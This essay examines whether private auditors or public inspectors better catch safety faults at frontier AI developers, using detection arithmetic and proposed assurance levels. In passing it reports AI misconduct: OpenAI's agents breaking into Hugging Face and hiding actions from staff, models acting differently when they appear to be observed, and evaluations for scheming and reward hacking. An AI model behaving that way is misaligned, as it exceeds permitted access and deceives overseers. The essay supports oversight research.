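# Whether third-party audits of AI developers' safety work can catch what regulators miss

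## What auditors, evaluators and inspectors do

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, publish some of the results, and decide largely for themselves when a model is fit to use or sell. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether the published safety claims are accurate, because much of the evidence is confidential.

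Private auditors and public inspectors could both narrow that gap. An auditor usually works by agreement with the developer, which shares some of its confidential material, while an inspector works for the state and can compel a company to hand things over. Private auditing has grown recently. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a post of 16 November 2026, named four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that would examine parts of the company's work from the inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the scheme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

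### Four activities and three parties

An audit compares what an organisation does with stated criteria. ANSI, the American standards institute, cites the international definition of an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging how far the organisation meets those criteria. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor must see non-public information and check the developer's safety claims as well as its practices.

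An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and is one part of an audit. In July 2026, for example, Apollo Research assessed OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol for sabotage, strategic deception and scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own), according to its *Scheming research* page. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement of a model or of the company running it, but the narrow sense makes it harder to mistake a model test for a full audit.

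Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. An auditor might rerun a sample of the developer's tests to see whether staff ran them as described. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar work, a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring).

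Public inspection is a check by officials who have legal power to enter premises, demand evidence or impose penalties. The clearest AI example is in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI tools before they go on the market.

Auditors also sort checks by who carries them out and for whom. In a first-party audit, a company checks itself. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) puts the AI ethics teams inside technology companies in this class. In a second-party audit, one side of a contract checks the other, as when a public body buying facial recognition software has it tested for bias. In a third-party audit, an independent outsider does the checking, as in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model and to information about how they used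 and monitored AI. METR judged whether AI agents inside those companies could start running without human knowledge or permission.

People disagree about who counts as a third party. ANSI includes regulators, and so do the international standard's notes, as the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces them. Raji and colleagues also classify the FDA's reviews as third-party. This usage is conventional, but it groups regulators with private auditors when we want to compare the two groups' results, so it helps to have a separate name for public inspection.

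The other disagreement is about whether an auditor with a contract can count as third-party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves the term for organisations with no contractual tie to the developer and classes hired firms, including the big accountancies, as second-party. *AI auditing* (2024) calls any auditor that has a contract with the audited company "internal", even one that the EU's Digital Services Act calls independent. Under either definition, the METR exercise and OpenAI's four assessors would probably not qualify as third-party. Brundage and colleagues instead treat the auditor's ties to the company as a threat to independence that rules have to manage. Their usage is more practical here because an auditor with no agreement rarely sees confidential evidence, and *AI auditing* itself acknowledges that such auditors struggle to get the information they need. Still, the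 stricter definitions highlight a real difficulty, because the agreement that gives an auditor access also gives the company leverage.

### What there is to check

Problems can lie outside the finished model as well as in it. Brundage and colleagues list dozens of kinds of evidence that a developer could let auditors examine, and most of them fall into seven areas.

| Area | Evidence an auditor could ask for | A fault that could hide there |
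|---|---|---|
| Training data and runs | Data summaries, records of runs, accounts of computing power | A large training run that the developer never disclosed |
| Model checkpoints (saved snapshots of a model during training) | Several versions, including some without safeguards | A dangerous ability in a version nobody outside tested |
| Test results | Prompts, scoring rules, full logs of the model's outputs | A report that gives only the favourable results |
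| Monitoring logs | Records of what models did, alerts, incident reports | Agents whose actions no monitor covers |
| Security | Access controls, storage of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | A well-guarded public product beside poorly guarded weights |
| Internal deployment (the developer's use of its own models) | Lists of internal tools and their permissions | An internal system with wider powers than the public one |
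| Decisions to continue or release | Minutes, checklists, escalation threads, staff interviews | A release that skipped the company's own safety gate |

A good result in one row is weak evidence about the others. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole company from one part an "abstraction error". An auditor may test the flagship product thoroughly while the company runs a riskier research version internally, or may approve a system whose filters the developer loosens a week later. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window becomes one component of an agent that makes long chains of tool calls.

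Audits have begun to cover several areas at once. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month engagement at OpenAI in which a team of six will look for attempts by models to subvert the company's controls. The team will ask whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can bring them out, whether they occur during internal deployment, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them.

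### From a fault to a repair

Here, a fault is anything at an AI developer that breaks a relevant standard or makes one of the developer's safety claims untrue. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng's *Measuring Audit Quality*, a paper on financial auditing, cites DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach and reports it. Discovery at an AI developer is complicated enough to split into three steps: the fault has to lie within the scope of the check, the auditor has to see evidence of it, and the auditor has to recognise that evidence as a sign of a fault. Reporting is the fourth step, and a failure at any of the four means that the fault goes uncaught.

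Scope often fails because of timing. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the point that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. (Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The point about timing holds regardless.)

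An audit's scope can include a fault that leaves no trace in the material the auditor sees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If staff have discussed a problem only there, the assessors must learn of it another way.

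Auditors need skill and time to recognise faults in the evidence they see. Three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. They may have had evidence of faults that neither they nor the agents noticed.

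The auditor then has to report what it found, and METR is open about the pressures at this step. The four companies in its pilot could not veto the public report, but each could leave silently before approving the use of its information. METR also sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Each of those choices can be defended, but together they will probably keep a few real faults out of the report. A finding that goes only to the developer may lead to a repair, but it doesn't help a regulator or customer decide whether to trust the company.

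The fifth step is acting on the findings, which is usually not up to the auditor. After METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the two groups had not verified the fixes. An auditor can therefore do the first four steps well and the fault can still remain. A regulator with the power to order a repair has an advantage here, which detection rates don't measure.

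### Added detection

Added detection is the share of all faults that an auditor catches and the regulator does not. An auditor's total number of findings is a poor measure of it. An auditor who reports forty faults adds only two if officials would have caught the other thirty-eight, while an auditor who reports five faults, all from records that officials never open, adds five.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tested vendors' facial recognition systems, but before 2019 it did not measure how accuracy differed between demographic groups. As a result, Raji and colleagues report, it went for years without noticing that the rate of mistaken identifications for Asian and African American faces could be as much as 100 times the rate for white men. Gender Shades, an audit by outsiders, drew attention to the problem first. The comparison with frontier AI is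 loose, since NIST was running a testing programme without an inspector's powers and Gender Shades did not rely on privileged access to a developer. But the case shows that a public body can test systems regularly and still miss a large fault because it does not measure the right thing.

The numbers in the following example are invented to show how the arithmetic works. The developer has given the auditor good access. The regulator has a slightly wider remit and reports everything it recognises, but it sees much less than the auditor.

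| Step | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Fault is in scope | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Checker sees the evidence | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Checker recognises the fault | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Checker reports it | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Share of all faults caught | 0.27 | 0.135 |

Each figure applies to the faults that remained after the step above it, so the overall share caught is the product of the four figures. This is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.27 for the auditor and 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.135 for the regulator. The auditor misses almost three in four faults even though its figure for each step is fairly high.

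This calculation assumes for now that the regulator and the auditor are independent, so whether one catches a fault has no bearing on whether the other does. The regulator misses 0.865 of all faults and the auditor catches 0.27 of those, which adds 0.865 × 0.27 = 0.23 to the share caught. Together they catch 0.37 of all faults.

If the client's influence cuts the auditor's reporting step from 0.8 to 0.2, the auditor's share falls to 0.07 and its addition to about 0.06, even though it has the same access and skill and recognises as many faults as before. The audit loses three quarters of its value, and people who read only the published report can't detect the loss.

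A weak audit can do net harm if officials relax because of false assurance, meaning confidence that the audit's evidence does not justify. If a favourable report from this compromised auditor led the regulator to seek less evidence, lowering the regulator's evidence step from 0.3 to 0.1, the two together would catch 0.11 of all faults, less than the 0.135 that the regulator caught alone.

It is also generous to assume that auditors and regulators find faults independently. Faults that the developer has hidden well are hard for anyone to find, so both will tend to catch the same easy ones. But even if the auditor found every fault the regulator found, the audit would still add 0.13 on the table's figures, because the auditor catches about twice as many faults as the regulator.

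That surplus disappears if the auditor loses its better access. If it works from the same file the developer sent to the regulator, and its scope lies wholly inside the regulator's, its evidence step drops to 0.3 and the share of all faults it reports drops to 0.12. If the auditor and officials judge the file separately, officials still miss half of the faults the auditor reports, so added detection is 0.06. If officials recognise every fault the auditor reports, added detection is zero. In both cases, the auditor and officials miss anything the developer left out of the file.

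Raji and colleagues note that the FDA has largely deferred to companies' own benchmarks on limited, retrospective data when assessing AI-enabled medical devices. An auditor who reviewed those benchmarks against the same criteria would probably add very little. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask for several teams "with no shared dependencies" at the most demanding of their four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit can justify.

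## The case that outside auditors see what regulators cannot

An audit adds most when the auditor sees evidence that officials never do. Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case that private auditors of frontier AI would see such evidence. They want private organisations, both commercial and non-profit, to carry out the audits under rules that governments set. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits, but they openly acknowledge several weak points in their argument.

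### The argument and the objections to it

Outsiders can't check a developer's safety claims from its published reports. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, system cards (the documents that developers publish about a model's behaviour and risks) often left out how the tests worked, and some didn't name the outside testers. Most of those testers had no more access than an ordinary user. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

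A company can mislead an auditor too, even unintentionally. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Testing the model directly doesn't fully solve the problem either. Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to be AI company staff, so an auditor's test sessions may not match what customers get. Both objections concern the kind of access an auditor needs, and neither suggests that an outsider with no access would do as well.

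Developers can't publish all their safety evidence, because some of it is dangerous or commercially valuable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for letting outsiders read the material and publish their conclusions, and mentions computing and training information as examples of what the company keeps private. Brundage and colleagues note that in biosecurity, even the test questions and answer keys may be unsafe to release. They suggest borrowing from company mergers, where "clean teams" read confidential files but stay out of any decision where that knowledge would create a conflict.

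But a company that decides which findings are too sensitive to publish can also hide embarrassing ones. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Amodei has ruled out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR can also publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, so readers would at least learn of a disagreement.

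The argument from secrecy has a larger gap. It supports letting someone read confidential material, but that person could just as well be an official. Brundage and colleagues themselves point out that American regulation of the largest banks and of nuclear plants already relies on people who work inside the companies with nearly the same access as an employee.

The case for *private* auditors therefore depends most on expertise. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and to adapt when developers change how they build models. But they also cite two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. Some government testers also had deeper access than most private ones, including to models' written reasoning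 and to internal documents.

Private auditors are short of people as well. Chiodo says that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and Brundage and colleagues want to train academics, including graduate students, to enlarge the small pool of experts. The shortage seems to affect the whole field. The private sector can offer better pay, which may attract scarce experts but doesn't increase their number.

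The case also assumes that a company will share information more readily with an assessor it trusts than with an official who can punish it. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers (security specialists invited to break into a company's systems). Brundage and colleagues expect AI audits to be similarly collaborative, with time for the developer to fix problems before the auditor publishes. Anthropic's behaviour in October 2026 partly fits this prediction. Reuters reported that Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams.

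However, a company that gives access voluntarily also decides how much to give. Anthropic still does not give METR access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of its models. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that both companies choose their reviewers. The examples from other industries establish that companies will share secrets with reviewers they choose, but not that the same companies would show an inspector less, especially one with the power to demand evidence.

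Finally, Brundage and colleagues expect the market to reward a good audit. Business customers and investors could rely on one shared assessment instead of each investigating the developer. Insurers, some of which now exclude harm from AI because they can't estimate the risk, could offer better terms to firms that use audited models. Without audits, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less.

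Brundage and colleagues raise most of the objections to this premise themselves. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, don't put business customers first or don't prioritise releasing products at all. Others may profit for a while from cutting corners. They also think insurance suits the everyday risks of AI in use better than the deeply uncertain risks of building frontier models, so market pressure is weakest where the potential harm is greatest. Customers reward a favourable report whether or not the audit was thorough, which gives a developer a reason to look for a lenient auditor. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when buying AI for uses such as health and defence, and they discuss wider legal mandates.

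### Why audit the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company as a whole, to avoid the "abstraction error" of judging it from one part. In security, that error could do serious harm. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the safeguards on the public version.

Auditors would examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance together. Hardware matters because if the company can't account for some of its computing power, it may have used that power for an undisclosed training run, or it may not know what its own teams are doing. Governance matters partly because it helps auditors decide how far to trust other evidence. They can judge a safety report better if they know who wrote it, what the writer stood to gain and who was responsible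 for the decision.

The proposed scope is also broader than that of some laws. It covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues judge that two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and do not cover social harms. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully covers every category except social harms, so auditors would have a smaller advantage in scope there.

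A wide-ranging audit is of limited use without a demanding standard. As Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, existing laws generally require a developer to have some safety policy but contain few substantive rules about what the policy must achieve. If auditors mainly check whether a company keeps its promises, they will find few faults in a company that promises little.

### The four assurance levels

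The AI Assurance Levels differ in what auditors examine and which assumptions they leave untested. The costs below are Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates, and the dates are their forecasts from January 2026. The forecasts for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | Length | Main access | Estimated cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through a software connection; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible |
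| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least several months | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | The full inner workings of all models; any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware samples and short-notice visits | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

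At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, make limited attempts to bypass the safeguards, and interview a few key staff. They take most of what the company tells them on trust. A reader can conclude that the auditors found no glaring problem in one system, for example that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that it could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The audit isn't designed to catch concealment, and it can also miss abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, as well as staff who don't follow the written policy.

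AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, confirm that the model they are testing is the one customers use, and compare decision records with what staff say happened. These checks can expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results. A reader may conclude that the company's account is accurate in the areas the auditors sampled, such as whether staff followed the rules for a particular release. That conclusion assumes that the sample is representative and that nobody at the company is actively deceiving the auditors.

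By AAL-3, auditors can examine any part of the company and follow large training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen. Automated monitoring tells them when a system changes, and a certificate stops being valid if the change is important enough. Someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. Readers may treat its conclusions as highly likely to be true, including a conclusion that the developer has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size. A company could still defeat the audit by compromising the monitoring equipment or colluding with others.

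AAL-4 is meant to hold up against a well-resourced company determined to cheat. Separate audit teams check the hardware for tampering and make unannounced inspections, and whistleblowers receive payment for revealing unaccounted-for computing power. Even if the company might have tried to evade the checks, a reader of the audit can conclude that it is complying, unless it found a method the designers had never thought of. Brundage and colleagues envision uses as demanding as verifying a US-China agreement on AI safety.

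They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. Apart from the results of their own tests, auditors at AAL-1 rely largely on the company's account of itself, which a regulator could also read. AAL-1 is therefore only a modest test of the argument that private auditors see evidence regulators cannot, because most of that claimed advantage begins at AAL-2.

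At AAL-4, private auditors become hard to distinguish from public inspectors. Unannounced visits are a familiar tool of inspectors, and Brundage and colleagues think government involvement would probably be needed for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems to fall in the middle of the scale. METR's access goes well beyond AAL-1, but AAL-3 would require full access to the models and authority to examine any decision.

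### The developers' narrower version

AI companies have described a smaller role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out how the frontier developers in the Forum use outside assessors. An assessor may confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests, reviewing their design or checking whether the results support the safety conclusion. It may also test the model with its own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. Sometimes the developer just needs more staff or specialist knowledge, and then the outsider is helping with the company's assessment, not really checking it.

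The Frontier Model Forum gives good reasons to bring in outsiders. It says outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find small but important problems, such as biased scoring or results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt. This is useful support for the view that companies miss faults in their own work, because the Forum is the developers' own industry body.

The Frontier Model Forum's approach differs from that of Brundage and colleagues mainly in who decides what to check. Under it, developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This is partly sensible, since the developer knows which results fall just short of a danger threshold and are therefore most worth repeating. But the developer also sets the scope of the check and the evidence available, so even a skilled assessor may never get the chance to find a fault.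 The Forum's report explicitly excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance. A good result from such an assessment can support a particular safety claim but can't show that the company as a whole is trustworthy.

### Confirming a slowdown

Outside auditors could also check whether developers that claim to have slowed down have done so. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A developer that slows down could lose ground to a rival that only claims to have done so, and a public promise gives neither of them much protection.

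Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in every frontier company. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its models and how it trains them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also quotes the essay's argument that laws take time, and that companies can agree on standards more easily in the meantime if outsiders can verify what each of them does. Anthropic made the commitment without waiting for its rivals. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that evaluators will stay permanently and may publish without the company's editorial control.

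Chiodo calls Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive", and Edwards fears that evaluators who sit beside staff will absorb the company's culture. Measuring the slowdown may be even harder, because evaluators would have to know that the company wasn't running a large training project out of their sight. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take claims about computing power on trust, and think that auditors could detect most large undisclosed runs only at AAL-3. Confirming a slowdown therefore seems to require AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues had described as very difficult eight months earlier. An embedded team might hear of a hidden run from staff, but not hearing of one would be weak evidence that none existed.

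### Audits alongside regulation

Brundage and colleagues say that auditing doesn't replace regulation and consider a purely private system inadequate. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, accredit or supervise them, and impose consequences for negligent or misleading audits. A new body would oversee the auditors, modeled on the board that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States. One of their reasons for keeping the checking itself in private hands is to avoid giving any single institution too much power over AI oversight, since governments will already regulate AI, enforce the rules and use AI for national security. This reason doesn't depend on auditors seeing more than regulators.

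Amodei has also proposed principles for a law, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), that would cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. Such a law would make part of the argument for private auditors less important. A developer that had to admit evaluators couldn't keep them out because it distrusted them, and it wouldn't need customers to reward it for taking part. The choice between private auditors and officials would then depend much more on which of them could recognise a fault.

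## The cases for public inspectors and for auditors who answer to a regulator

A law that required developers to give evaluators access would still have to settle who the evaluators are and whom they answer to. Some critics of private auditing think government officials should do the audits. Others would keep private auditors but have the state license them, set the standard they apply, check their work and receive their reports.

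Few people defend the first view without qualification. Its premises come mostly from critics who accept some role for private auditors and might reject its conclusion.

### The argument for public inspectors

An auditor whom a company admits voluntarily sees only what the company agrees to show. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. According to Raji and colleagues, the auditors reviewed the documentation for just one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. HireVue also managed the public release of the results and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading them.

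Frontier developers did only slightly better. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven specialists graded nine AI companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. They found that almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it, so the testers missed much of its internal deployment. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to embedded evaluators, but each company chose its own.

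The main problem is that anyone without a legal right of entry needs the developer's consent to inspect, whether they are a private auditor or a public official.

The second premise is that an auditor can't fail a company without a binding standard. The White House Accord commits its signatories to bring in outside auditors, but according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it has no detailed rules on what the auditors must test, no penalties and no agency to supervise compliance. An auditor could report serious weaknesses under the accord, and the developer would have broken no rule.

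Developers' own safety policies are a poor substitute for outside standards. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the thresholds for stronger safeguards were rarely quantitative, and that OpenAI's leadership could override its internal Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Companies that set their own standards can change them to avoid failing them. Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that voluntary commitments are a start but need enforceable standards and independent oversight.

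However, officials can also lack a standard or any power to act. In May 2026 the White House was considering a plan for intelligence officials to examine new models before release, possibly without the power to block them. Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. So this premise supports binding rules, which private auditors could also apply.

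The third premise is that assessors who depend on a client soften their findings, either because the client pays them or because they befriend its staff. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that payments from Google DeepMind and OpenAI limited the independence of the companies' outside testers. Chiodo, objecting to Amodei's plan, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Friday nights and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. A public inspector with a desk at the company could make friends there too, so Chiodo's point isn't in itself an argument for officials. The argument about money favours officials more clearly, because an inspector doesn't lose a customer by writing a harsh report.

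Some people want officials to investigate after something goes wrong. Common Dreams reported that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for an agency to investigate AI companies after the attack on Hugging Face. The obvious model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and, as Raji and colleagues mention, has analysed crashes of self-driving cars. Such an investigator starts from a known failure, so it doesn't have to guess where to look, and the company can't simply decline to take part.

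But by then the harm has already happened, and someone has to tell the agency about it. Early press coverage described OpenAI's agents as trying to do as well as possible on a test. Arnold and Llerena relied on METR's later report for the more worrying account, in which hundreds of agents coordinated and took steps to hide their actions from staff. Private evaluators therefore supplied much of the evidence for creating a public investigator.

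Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) make the most systematic case for having public officials do some of the auditing. They compared who audits in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe and uncertain, checking was costly, information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the market. Frontier AI has most of these features. Their paper, *Public vs Private Bodies*, recommends that officials or their appointed experts take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, which concern critical risks and need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could audit governance, do most security checks and run standard benchmark tests.

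Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison recorded who audits in each industry but didn't measure whether those auditors catch more faults. They assume that an arrangement works when it suits the conditions of its industry. Their study is good evidence that governments usually get involved when an industry is dangerous and concentrated, but only weak evidence that officials are better at auditing.

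### False assurance

The last premise is that a favourable audit can leave everyone worse off. This happens only if readers believe the report covers more than it does, and someone who would have looked for faults therefore stops looking.

Readers often misjudge what a report covers, and companies encourage the mistake. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed perfect accuracy across all demographic groups using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues point out that the claim did not address how Clearview had obtained images of people's faces, which was the subject of legal action in several places. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, argue that because "audit" has no settled meaning in AI, outsiders struggle to verify a company's claim that it has been audited, and that such claims may make harm worse.

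Even an honest report can mislead if its scope is too narrow. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, describes an evaluator who agrees to test only what the developer asked about and writes a favourable report. Customers may read the report as an endorsement of the whole system, even if the major risks lie outside its scope.

There is much less evidence that favourable audits make regulators relax, and none of these examples involves an official who inspected less because of one. The closest case that Raji and colleagues cite is a study of restaurants, where compliance notices were a poor guide to food safety. Inspectors there spent too much time checking whether the notices were accurate and too little on hazards. They were distracted rather than reassured, although the effect on food safety could be similar. Reassurance is still plausible,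 because an agency with few inspectors often picks its targets by apparent risk, and a favourable audit would move a developer down the list.

Whether this does net harm depends on how good the audit is. In the earlier invented example, the auditor catches 27% of all faults and the regulator catches 13.5% on its own. Even if the regulator stopped looking altogether, the auditor would catch twice as many faults as the regulator did. If the client's influence cut the auditor's share to about 7%, and the two worked independently, their combined total would fall below 13.5% only if the regulator's own share dropped below about 7%, a loss of nearly half its detections.

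In terms of detection, then, false assurance does net harm only if the audit catches less than the regulator would have caught alone. If the audit is worthless, any relaxation at all is a loss. If it's moderately good, officials would have to relax a great deal. (This leaves out repairs, which a regulator can sometimes order.)

Officials can create false assurance too. A government approval probably carries more weight with the public than a private certificate, so a mistaken approval could do more damage.

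### What officials lack

The obvious objection to public inspectors is that governments don't have enough qualified people. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House and is now at OpenAI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that in mid-2026 he knew nobody in the Trump administration with frontier AI experience. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's own testing body, had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Officials were nevertheless restricting new model releases, and Ball thought even they didn't know what a company had to do to win approval. He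 was writing in a personal capacity, but he wasn't a neutral observer, because his employer's newest model was among those restricted. Still, his account shows that officials without a standard for approval may simply refuse permission, which reduces some risks but doesn't find faults.

Governments could hire more people. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country with an AI industry the size of America's would need hundreds of public staff for auditing, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. These staff would also need the right expertise. More than 70% of the members of the FDA's auditing teams are technical specialists. The estimate is rough and may now be too low, because it is based on the industry's size in 2024. Recruiting that many people from a small pool would be hard for an agency, but it is possible for a government that already staffs nuclear and aviation regulators.

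Capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees or some other interest group, is harder to fix with money. Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, argues that a single licensing body would face political pressure from the AI industry and from its opponents, and that AI's risks are too varied for one body to handle. He would have private organisations do much of the verification instead. Repeated contact with companies can also compromise officials. Raji and colleagues cite research on food safety inspectors, who may learn more by visiting the same premises often but also become more exposed to social pressure and even bribery. The inspected company doesn't pay officials' wages, which is a real advantage, but they can still be influenced.

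Officials also depend on what companies report. Hatheway notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation works through voluntary agreements with developers, so, like a private auditor, it needs their consent. Even agencies with strong powers can't inspect everyone. Raji and colleagues found that, because capacity is limited, public inspections tend to start from a complaint or an estimate of risk.

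In nursing homes, complaints predicted how well a home would do at its next inspection. Residents and their families can see what happens in a home, but if only an AI company's staff use a model, a complaint about a fault in it would have to come from an employee. The Future of Life Institute found that only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy.

These replies show that today's officials couldn't do the whole job, but private auditors might not do it better, since they recruit from the same small pool of people and need the company's consent.

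### Auditors who answer to a regulator

Supporters of the second view want to keep private expertise but remove the client's control over it. Raji and colleagues developed the main academic version by comparing audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health and other fields. They warn that an audit may be no different from a company checking itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has to do little afterwards.

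Their proposal would take most of those choices away from the company. A regulator or an accreditation body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay for the audit. An oversight board would set the scope and standards of audits and monitor the auditors. It could discipline auditors who broke the rules, require auditors to rotate between companies and stop them selling other services to the companies they audit. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, which summarises Raji's ideas for a general audience, the board would also certify auditors, and a national incident-reporting system would help determine whom to audit first.

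The board is modeled on the one that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States. Congress created the US board in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as auditing, and Andersen feared losing a lucrative client.

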